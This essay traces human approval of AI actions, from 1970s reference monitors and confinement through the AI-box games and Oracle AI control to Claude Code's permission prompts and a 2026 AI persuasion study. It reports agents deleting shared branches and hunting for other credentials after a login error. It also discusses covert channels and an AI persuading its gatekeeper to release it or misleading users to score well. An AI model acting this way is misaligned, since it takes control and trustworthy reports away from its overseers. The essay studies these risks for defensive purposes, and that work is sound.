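# Asking permission before acting: from early forum proposals for controlling AI to the approval prompts of today's agents

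## Permission, confinement and human approval before AI agents

Some AI systems can run commands, change files and send messages as well as write text. One way to use such a system without fully trusting it is to let it act only with a person's approval. People debated this arrangement on mailing lists and forums from 2002 onwards, and AI laboratories later included it in their research and guidance. Since 2023 it has been a routine feature of commercial products, especially tools that write software. Computer security has a much older version of the idea, and engineers who design remote-controlled machines have another.

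In an example from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, a programmer tells the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Branches are named lines of work within a software project. The tool lists the remote branches, which are on a server shared with colleagues, selects those whose names fit a pattern, and issues a command to delete them, although the programmer may have meant only the local branches on their own machine. The example is adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, which includes real deletions of this sort. Under Claude Code's original default, the user would have had to approve the command before it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this default required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

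The agent is the AI system that takes the actions. The approver is the person or second AI model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. The gate is the point at which the action waits for that decision. In Claude Code, the gate is a permission prompt, a dialog where the user allows or refuses one action. A sandbox limits in advance which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, so a forbidden action fails without an approver having to refuse it.

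The reliability of an approval gate depends on what makes the agent stop. With an enforced gate, the software around the agent withholds the command whatever the agent decides. A self-imposed gate exists only because the developers trained or told the agent to stop and ask, so it works only when the agent does so. In one example from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking permission, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might get it in. An instruction to ask first gives little protection in such a case, because the agent's fault was that it didn't ask.

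### Five choices

Anyone who builds an approval system has to decide who approves, which actions need approval, what the approver sees, and what happens if the approver refuses or nobody answers. Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic has changed some of these decisions over time.

At first, the user answered every approval prompt. But Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the prompts, and it worries about approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many prompts, most of them for harmless actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an AI model replaced the prompts by default on several subscription plans in August 2026.

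Requiring approval for every action is cautious but slow. In auto mode, where the model approves actions, the agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project, because the programmer can inspect and reverse those edits. Most shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project go to the model for approval. The software developer Simon Willison published the rules that ship with the product, which list deleting remote branches under the heading "Git Destructive".

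An approver's decision can depend on what it sees. A person at a prompt may read both the command and any explanation the agent gave for it. Anthropic's engineers show the model approver only the user's messages and the agent's commands. They removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the approver into a bad decision. They accept the drawback that if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the approver cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

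An approval system also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer. The prompt can wait indefinitely, but then a job started in the evening may have made no progress by morning. Alternatively, the prompt can expire and count as a refusal or an approval. In auto mode, the software stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, and asks the user. If the program is running with no user at the screen, it shuts down.

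Until refusals reach that limit, the agent receives the reason for each one and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This instruction is a self-imposed gate, since it works only if the agent follows it. The refusal count is an enforced gate for agents that keep trying to get the same result.

### Gates and walls in the 1970s

The designers of time-sharing computers, which many people used at once, faced the same choices. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one machine. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer but did not protect against a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs. To address that threat, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use any other program,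 file or device against a list of what the user running it may do.

The list can be laid out as a table, with a row for each subject (a user or a program running for them), a column for each object (a file, device or other program), and the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute, in each cell. Anderson required the mechanism that consults the table to be tamper-proof, and required the system to invoke it on every access. The mechanism also had to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they would have no reason to believe that it works.

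Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

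Anderson's requirements still work well as a checklist for an agent's gate. If the agent can edit its own permission settings, the gate is not tamper-proof. If the user has given standing permission to run any Python program, the gate no longer covers much, since a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. Anthropic's auto mode suspends such blanket permissions for that reason. The requirement that the gate be small is harder to meet. A short piece of code that compares commands with a list is small enough, but a large language model acting as approver is not, at least in Anderson's sense that someone can assure the completeness of its tests.

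Anderson's monitor differs greatly from a permission prompt because it looks up the answer in a table that some authority filled in beforehand. With a prompt, a person is asked to decide when the request arrives.

A year later, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, named the problem of preventing a program from leaking the data it is given. Suppose a customer gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it may still pass the data it was given to the service's owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others use channels that the service legitimately needs. For example, the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the amount on it can carry information. The subtlest leaks use covert channels, which were never intended for communication.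 A program can vary how heavily it loads the machine to signal to another program that is monitoring the machine's speed.

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is enough to confine it but, as Lampson notes, quite impractical, since even ordinary requests to the operating system are calls. The workable version lets a confined program call others that are either trusted or also confined. The operating system must be trusted. It must find every channel through which data could leave and either block it or ensure that it carries only what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a moderately complex system. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting how much data the covert channels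 can carry.

Lampson also remarks that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The same is true of enforced gates in general, since they hold without any assumption about the program's internals. Lampson never promised that a program that works when free will still work in confinement, and today's sandbox users have the same problem whenever a task needs the network. Confinement also doesn't stop a program from doing the wrong thing within its permissions. The agent in the branch example had legitimate access to the shared server. A sandbox that allows it to publish work there may well allow it to delete work there too, and then somebody has to judge the particular action.

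In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from the experience of the period. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They saw it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to a well-meaning but careless agent as much as to a hostile one.

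Several of the other principles bear directly on the five choices. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless there is a reason to grant it. If a designer wrongly leaves something off a list of permissions, a user is locked out and complains, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions lets access through and may never be noticed. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, as an "always allow" button does. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to gain access.

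Psychological acceptability means that people can routinely apply the protection correctly, so the interface should be easy to use and match their own picture of what they are protecting. This conflicts with complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked, when a person has to do the checking, because a person can't check a million accesses as consistently as a machine can. Saltzer and Schroeder did not work through that conflict, probably because hardware or software nearly always did the checking in their designs.

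Human approval has only a minor part in the paper. In one example, an airline withholds passenger lists from its reservation staff so that a police request for one will reach the right level of management. The glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before access, which lets a person judge whether the access is needed. The word did not catch on, but its definition fairly describes a permission prompt.

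### Approval and veto

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator steers from a distance with some help from a computer. Fully autonomous machines were not feasible, so the two researchers asked how the operator and computer might divide the work. They described ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

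The step that matters most for approval is the one from level 5 to level 6. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action, tells the human, and carries it out unless the human objects in time. The two can look almost the same to an operator who is paying attention, who sees the same proposal and can stop it in either case. But moving from approval to veto makes silence count as consent instead of refusal, which matters when the operator is absent or busy. Suppose that the programmer in the branch example has gone to lunch. At level 5 the computer waits and the work is delayed by an hour, whereas at level 6 the branches are gone by the time the programmer returns.

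Later writers blurred the scale somewhat. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) compares the original three-page table with the ten-line summary that most people cite. In the summary, level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto", but in the original the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which is much closer to approval. The original title also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", while later researchers applied the levels to whole systems and long activities. Sheridan later commented that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

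The restriction to a single step matters for agents because a coding agent may take hundreds of steps in an afternoon. A user who approves each command is at level 5 for every step. A user who approves a plan in the morning and then leaves is at level 5 for the plan but near level 10 for every step within it, so no single level describes the arrangement. Johnson and colleagues raise a related problem with the order of the levels. A computer that merely offers options sits low on the scale, but if it filters them and the human has no other way of knowing what they are, much of the power lies with the computer. An agent has similar power over an approver who knows only what the agent chooses to report.

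### What happened when ordinary users were the approvers

Sheridan and Verplank had trained operators in mind, but personal computers and phones made ordinary users the approvers. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* traces the Unix command sudo and Windows User Account Control back to the principle of least privilege. Both let a user take on administrative rights for a single task and otherwise work without them. Microsoft introduced User Account Control with Windows Vista in 2007. When a program needs rights to change the system, Windows holds it and asks the user to consent. Windows enforces this check at the moment of action, when the user has usually just tried to install or open something and wants to continue.

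Android, Google's operating system for phones, at first asked for permission earlier, before the user installed an application. It listed the permissions the application requested, from a set of 134 in the version current around 2011, and the user could either accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether this worked. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside phone applications, and quizzed each of them on three permission warnings. In a laboratory, they also watched 25 people find and install an application on their own phones.

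In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% did not know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. A majority of respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation at some time because of its permissions, but when Felt and colleagues asked the laboratory participants for details, 20% could give them. The laboratory group was small, and 17% of it is about four people. The figure is more credible because a survey twelve times the size, with participants recruited differently, produced the same share.

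Felt and colleagues called the system neither a total success nor a complete failure. A fifth of the laboratory participants both noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well, and such people might protect other users by writing reviews. Reviews suit an application that thousands of people install, but they help much less when an agent asks to delete particular branches, because only one person will ever see that request.

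Browser warnings gave a more encouraging result. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used the measuring tools built into Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome to record how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during their own browsing. According to the news site Threatpost, the data came from May and June 2013 and covered only warnings that users could bypass. People went ahead after a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter of those in Chrome. These warnings flag sites that infect computers or imitate other sites to steal passwords. Firefox users went ahead after a third of SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot establish a trustworthy encrypted connection. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can be effective in practice and that designers should not dismiss them.

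Chrome's SSL warning did far worse, with users going ahead about 70% of the time. This was partly because of its design. When Google later changed the warning's appearance to steer people towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it in everyday use rose from 37% to 62%. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that users went past about a fifth of Chrome's malware warnings, and that their browsing history and the site's reputation also affected whether they complied.

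Felt and colleagues measured phone users' attention and understanding, while the browser studies counted clicks, which cannot show whether a person decided well. Someone who ignores an SSL warning on a harmless but badly configured site has made no mistake. The contrast between the phone and browser results is still large, probably because the warnings themselves were so different. A malware warning is rare, names a specific danger and offers an easy way back. Android showed its permission list at nearly every installation, after the user had already pressed "Download", and the list looked much the same for a flashlight app as for spyware. A coding agent's prompts are more like the Android list because they are frequent, usually harmless, and delay something the user has asked for.

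The phone and browser studies came too late to inform the first arguments about guarding an advanced AI, but the relevant engineering ideas were already available. The reference monitor, confinement, least privilege and the difference between approval and veto were all in print by 1978, twenty-four years before the mailing-list debates of 2002. That engineering literature hardly considered a program that could argue with the person deciding what to allow.

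## The human gatekeeper in early online debate, 2002 to 2012

In the early 2000s, subscribers to two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, discussed how technology might transform human life, and many expected machines more intelligent than people. A recurring proposal was for programmers to build such a machine in isolation and for a person to decide whether to release it. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the usual argument as a dialogue. The first speaker wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" one would persuade the programmers to let it out.

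The second speaker's view was that of Yudkowsky himself, then a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The person who decides whether to release the AI became known as the gatekeeper. Sealed hardware enforces the gate, but the gatekeeper can still decide to open it. Yudkowsky argued that security measures around the machine do nothing to protect the gatekeeper. The conversation is also hard to remove from the design because, like the bill in Lampson's example of confinement, it is a channel with a legitimate purpose. Without it, the programmers could not become convinced that the AI was safe.

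A gatekeeper's mistake would also be far more serious than a programmer's mistake at one of today's permission prompts, where wrongly approving a command may mean losing some files. A gatekeeper who releases the AI approves everything it does afterward and may have no way to contain it again.

### The AI-box experiment

The first speaker in the dialogue insists that he could always say no. Yudkowsky offered to test this in a private text chat, with himself as the AI and the doubter as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand, as firmly as they liked, not to let the AI out. If they had not released it by the end of the chat, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

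After two such games he published a protocol. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account of a much later game, summarises the main rules. The AI player may not use real-world inducements, such as bribes or threats of physical harm, but may threaten the gatekeeper within the fiction. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words that release it doesn't count. The gatekeeper must also keep talking for at least two hours. The AI player has no minimum and may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

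The gatekeeper can refuse without a good reason, answering a careful argument with a bad one or with a single letter. Both players agree to keep their conversation private and report only the result.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean played it in July for $20. Both released the AI. The second game took about four hours, twice the minimum.

Yudkowsky described three more games in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). By then people were offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing him. He thought these challengers were curious and did not really believe he could not persuade them, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it before he played. He won the first game, lost the next two and then stopped, saying he disliked the person he became when he started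 to lose.

That makes three wins in five games. The games were not very comparable, because they had different gatekeepers and different financial terms. Russell and McFadzean gave up a payment of $10 or $20 by releasing the AI, whereas the later gatekeepers had to pay a large sum if they released it. Even if the games had been comparable, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

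Other people tried to repeat the experiment on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. The best-documented attempts are by a user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage then reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, against a user called SoundLogic, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Many people offered to play, and Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids to find out whether the win had been luck. Neither gatekeeper released the AI. One of them, Alexei, had agreed to pay $300 for the game and $750 if he released the AI, and they talked for two and a half hours, exchanging about 13,000 words. Tuxedage reported further wins by the end of the year.

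Tuxedage also changed the rules. Yudkowsky's version let the gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other websites during the game. Tuxedage banned both as contrary to the spirit of the exercise. This removed an effective defence, because a gatekeeper who reads nothing is very hard to persuade. But such a gatekeeper also learns nothing about whether the AI is safe, and the original proposal was to keep the AI in until its programmers were convinced that it was.

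Despite these wins, Tuxedage told readers that the AI winning was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". Tuxedage knew of many games by then, but of only one person besides Yudkowsky and Tuxedage who had won as the AI. Nobody kept a complete record, so the AI's overall win rate is unknown. The forum's readers probably heard more about the surprising games than about those in which the gatekeeper kept refusing for two hours.

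### Objections on the list

Michael Wiik, a subscriber to the Extropians list, called the experiment ridiculous. He asked what it would prove, and what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, including about following the protocol. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has final authority on what breaks the rules. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email saying they let it out, so the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent would itself show something.

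People kept saying that they could not imagine anything that would persuade them against their will, and Yudkowsky wanted only to show them that they were wrong. A few games are enough for this, because someone who confidently says that nothing could make them open the box, and then opens it the same evening, was overconfident. Using a human as the AI strengthens the argument, since a more capable persuader should do at least as well. The games that the AI player lost do little to support the other side, because a human's failure to persuade someone doesn't show that a superhuman machine would fail.

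But anyone designing an approval system needs to know how often approvers give way and what makes this more or less likely. The games provide very little evidence on either question.

Colin Hales thought the scenario made no sense. He wrote that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or to suggest exposing the AI to the outside world during training and boxing it afterwards. Neither proposal would matter if humans could not keep the AI in the box.

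Hales (2002) was not persuaded, and thought the experiment was a good game but a flawed picture of a real situation. He argued that an AI raised in isolation might never become useful and would learn the lessons of isolation and deprivation, which he called a recipe for an AI worth fearing. He preferred to leave it outside the box from the first day so that it could learn niceness from openness. On the narrower point, later developments support Yudkowsky's reply more than Hales's objection. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing and restrict what they can reach afterwards, so a confined system can know a great deal about people.

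Hal Finney was more impressed by the results, but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They had said they were firm, but he wondered what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, offer reasons for refusing to let the AI out, and publish the exchange. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

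The later games partly support Finney's doubt. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to lose $20 or less by releasing the AI, and one of the three with higher stakes. The gatekeeper who lost that higher-stakes game later recalled having set out not to care about the money, mainly out of curiosity about Yudkowsky's methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious motive outside the game.

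A large bet does not obviously make the game more realistic, however. It gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even after the AI has convinced them, within the story, that release would be best. Someone guarding a real AI would not have that reason, and might even have a reason to say yes if the system were worth a lot of money outside the box. But they would also have far more to fear from a mistake than any player did.

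Sandberg (2002) proposed a role-playing version of the experiment with a committee of gatekeepers and a stronger motive for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky was interested but wanted people to report such games separately. He wrote that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas the experiment could validly have found that the AI had no chance. The committee was probably the most practical suggestion in the thread. It applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege to people, since the AI would have to persuade several of them. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage each faced one gatekeeper at a time, so we cannot learn from their games how much a committee would help.

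Another subscriber asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he thought readers would say that what they read wouldn't have convinced them. If they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

This has some merit, since an AI player would presumably say different things to a different gatekeeper. But the secrecy makes the experiment much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave way to an argument that would also work on someone guarding a real machine, or to something that matters only between two people playing a game. In Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic, a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which eases suspicions of cheating but doesn't answer this question.

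The players were also self-selected. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a later essay, criticizes them as the wrong people to guard a box because they had thought a lot about strange AI scenarios and were unusually willing to let an argument change their minds. That willingness is useful in most research but is a weakness in a guard. This criticism of the sample seems right to me, but the remedy is less clear, because someone who never changes their mind is also a poor judge of whether an AI is safe.

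When later asked whether they stood by their decision to release the AI, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought they did not. They did not see it as purely a spur-of-the-moment lapse, though, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while. A gatekeeper can therefore agree sincerely and regret it within days. A compulsory delay between the decision and the release might catch some of these cases, provided the AI could not keep talking to the gatekeeper in the meantime.

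### From a bet to a systematic analysis

Sandberg returned to the subject ten years later with two colleagues at the University of Oxford. Their peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions.

An oracle differs from the AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue because its owners mean to use it while it is still in the box. They might ask it for a medical treatment or an engineering design and never consider releasing it. Nobody then has to decide whether to let it out, but people still face the gatekeeper's problem with each answer, because they must decide whether to believe it and whether to act on it.

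The article compares several ways to control such a system. Physical limits restrict what it can reach, for example by keeping it on an isolated computer that can only send text. Of these methods, they are the closest to a modern sandbox. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought every oracle should have them but that they were not enough, because an oracle is useful only if its answers leave the box and influence somebody. Even if the isolation works perfectly, the oracle can persuade its handler to release it. It may not need to be released if people carry out a harmful plan they don't fully understand.

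Rules for handlers try to protect that weak point by restricting who speaks to the oracle, which questions are allowed and what may be done with the answers. For instance, a rule might keep the people who ask the questions away from the controls that could connect the machine to a network, so that a handler who has been persuaded to release the oracle cannot do it alone. But people have to keep following the rules while talking to something that may argue much better than they do, and the most tempting answers will be the ones that give them a reason to make an exception.

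Motivational methods try to shape the system's goals. An oracle whose goals gave it no reason to escape or mislead would be far safer to talk to, and the other safeguards would matter less. But its designers would have to specify the right goal and get the system to adopt it, which is the general problem that confinement was supposed to let them postpone. Even a harmless-sounding goal can cause trouble, since a system whose only goal is to answer accurately may have a reason to acquire more computers to work out its answers. Like a self-imposed gate, motivational methods depend on the system's own disposition.

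Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. They found problems with every method, but thought the methods were immature and could improve with more study. The article offers arguments but no experiments, and nobody had measured how well a machine could persuade people compared with a skilled human, so the factual question behind the AI-box games remained open.

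### Measuring persuasion in 2026

Researchers have since measured AI's ability to persuade people, although not with gatekeepers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

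In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online panel to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

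| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human's persuasiveness, and none of the estimates exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the human's group.

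The AI did lose its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it to about 92 seconds per message and limited its messages to roughly 50 words, as the debaters' had been. They attribute most of its normal lead to the amount of information it can deliver. The builders of a box could impose the same limits on its text channel, with little drawback except slower conversations. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had won their games typing at human speed.

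The fourth experiment measured an action: participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The sum is tiny, so the result is weak evidence about decisions in which the person has a lot to lose.

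The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up after about four and a half months also detected no effect on donations. This is reassuring about the political influence of a single conversation, but less so about a gatekeeper, who only has to stay persuaded long enough to open the box.

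It is hard to say how much of this applies to a trained gatekeeper. The participants were paid survey-takers with no instruction to resist and nothing to lose by changing their minds, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a machine. A gatekeeper would know they were talking to an AI, could prepare, and would start with a strong presumption against release. Someone who is almost certain that they should refuse may move 13 points and still refuse. The researchers coached the persuaders, so the study does not show whether training helps people resist. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but did not test it.

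Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This result seems the most relevant to approvers, because one who relies on the same sense would be poorly placed to judge an agent's account of its actions. An approver would do better to check that account against independent records or, like Anthropic's model approver, not see it at all.

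## Proposals that a person review the plan before it is carried out, 2011 to 2016

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption in the gatekeeper debates that an AI would act on its own once someone released it. In a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, he described a "tool AI" that would work out the best course of action and show it to a person, who would decide what to do. One of his criticisms of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, in May 2012 was that it had neglected this idea.

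Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, took Google Maps as his model. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, choose another or ignore the advice. Karnofsky set out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short procedures:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
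|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the existing data | The same |
| 2 | Describe that action to the user, with its likely intermediate outcomes and other high-scoring actions | Carry out the action |

Programmers can leave out the code that carries out a plan if they can separate it from the code that calculates the plan. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for nearly all existing software. Leaving out the code for acting creates an unusually strong enforced gate, because the program has no way to carry out its plan. This design is also more cautious than Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, where the computer carries out the approved action itself.

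Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had analysed. He took their oracle to be an agent with its own goals, trapped in a box. A tool would have no goals, so it might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no reason to trick the person reading the answer.

Some people had objected that a tool might do something dangerous while gathering data. Karnofsky replied that the tool would work from fixed data and, if it needed more, would recommend how to collect it. He added that people could stop reviewing particular steps once they had seen the tool's proposals work as intended. The "always allow" button in today's permission prompts is based on much the same reasoning.

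Others had told him that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. He answered that anyone who ignored ordinary caution would probably ignore any theory of safe AI too. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (June 2012), Yudkowsky examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn. The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, predicts the outcome of every possible action, picks the action with the highest score and reports it. Yudkowsky thought each of these steps hid a serious problem.

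No program can try every possible action, so it has to search selectively. The plan it showed the user would depend partly on what the user wanted and partly on which plans were easy to find. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone can check whether a series of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. To outdo people at problems like this, the system would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than looking up routes.

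Reporting the plan is also difficult. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by their own reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. After users had accepted a dozen answers they could not check, the system's designers would want to require plans that people could understand.

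Yudkowsky's central argument is that the system could score well on that requirement by manipulating or misleading the user. If its score depends on the user's reaction, such as how happy they are, it does well by producing that reaction, even by persuading them to take drugs. If its score depends on how well things turn out, a false statement can score higher than a true one whenever it leads the user to do something the system rates more highly.

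Even scoring the system on accuracy could teach it much of what it would need to mislead people. A description made up entirely of true statements can still leave someone with the wrong idea, so the score would have to measure the accuracy of the user's beliefs. To score well, the system would need to model what the user understands and choose its words by predicting how they would affect that understanding.

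An accurate forecast can also be harmful. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks the system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast true and ends the disease at no cost.

Karnofsky had suggested that tool AI might make the institute's research unnecessary. Yudkowsky answered that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because either would need a model of the world and a way to locate the user and their wishes within it. He also denied that the institute had been negligent, since leading AI researchers had favoured many different solutions and hardly any had favoured tool AI. He added that most software acts without asking a person first, as when a computer reallocates memory or a trading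 program places an order, because human advice is usually not worth the effort of getting it.

Near the end he admitted that he had tried to work out precisely what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, and had made little progress. Karnofsky, with whom he was debating the value of this safeguard, had not worked it out either.

### Whether a simple display would be enough

Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more detailed procedure. He based it on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, because its equations left less room for misunderstanding. He assumed that someone had found an efficient way to approximate it.

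1. Programmers write a program that computes the best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects. The printing and answering follow fixed rules that serve no goal, and the program cannot carry out the policy.
2. People examine the output. If the policy looks destructive, they adjust the program and run it again.
3. Once the policy looks safe and desirable, they carry it out by other means.
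4. They repeat the process until they trust the results, and then consider automating more of it.

He intended the fixed rules to solve the scoring problem. A program that does not choose its explanation to achieve a goal has no incentive to choose a misleading one.

Yudkowsky doubted that such rules could exist. AIXI predicts what its sensors will detect, using a vast collection of programs that may represent the world in any way, so a display routine would have nothing recognisable to translate. He accepted that someone might build a superhuman planner whose reasoning people could read, but thought this would at least be hard.

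Karnofsky said that ordinary developers solve this problem regularly. He could not have understood the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the map lets him see what the software recommends and roughly why. Yudkowsky considered Google Maps far too simple a comparison. He cited the program that won a million-dollar contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations, which combined 107 algorithms and whose choices could not easily be explained. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of explaining them, and asked for real cases in which proving safety in advance had worked better than building, inspecting and adjusting. Another reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software, but Karnofsky and Yudkowsky never settled the matter.

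Experience with language models has since supported Yudkowsky on the narrower point. An agent's account of its plan comes from the same trained model that made the plan, not from a fixed display routine, and Anthropic's engineers hide such accounts from the model that approves actions because they might persuade it. Karnofsky was closer to right about method, since developers mostly improve these systems by running them, inspecting the results and adjusting, rather than by proving them safe beforehand.

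Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the oracle article, sided with the sceptics. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) observed that a realistic plan would tell people to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or, most likely, type a certain sequence of commands, rather than say "cure all diseases". People would have to judge the plan by a summary, so he considered the ability to write a good summary nearly the whole problem. He argued that they could not solve it by picking the best of several summaries, because they would not know what the summaries described. They could train the system on small problems and spot-check its work, but he thought this was weak security for plans that might affect everyone.

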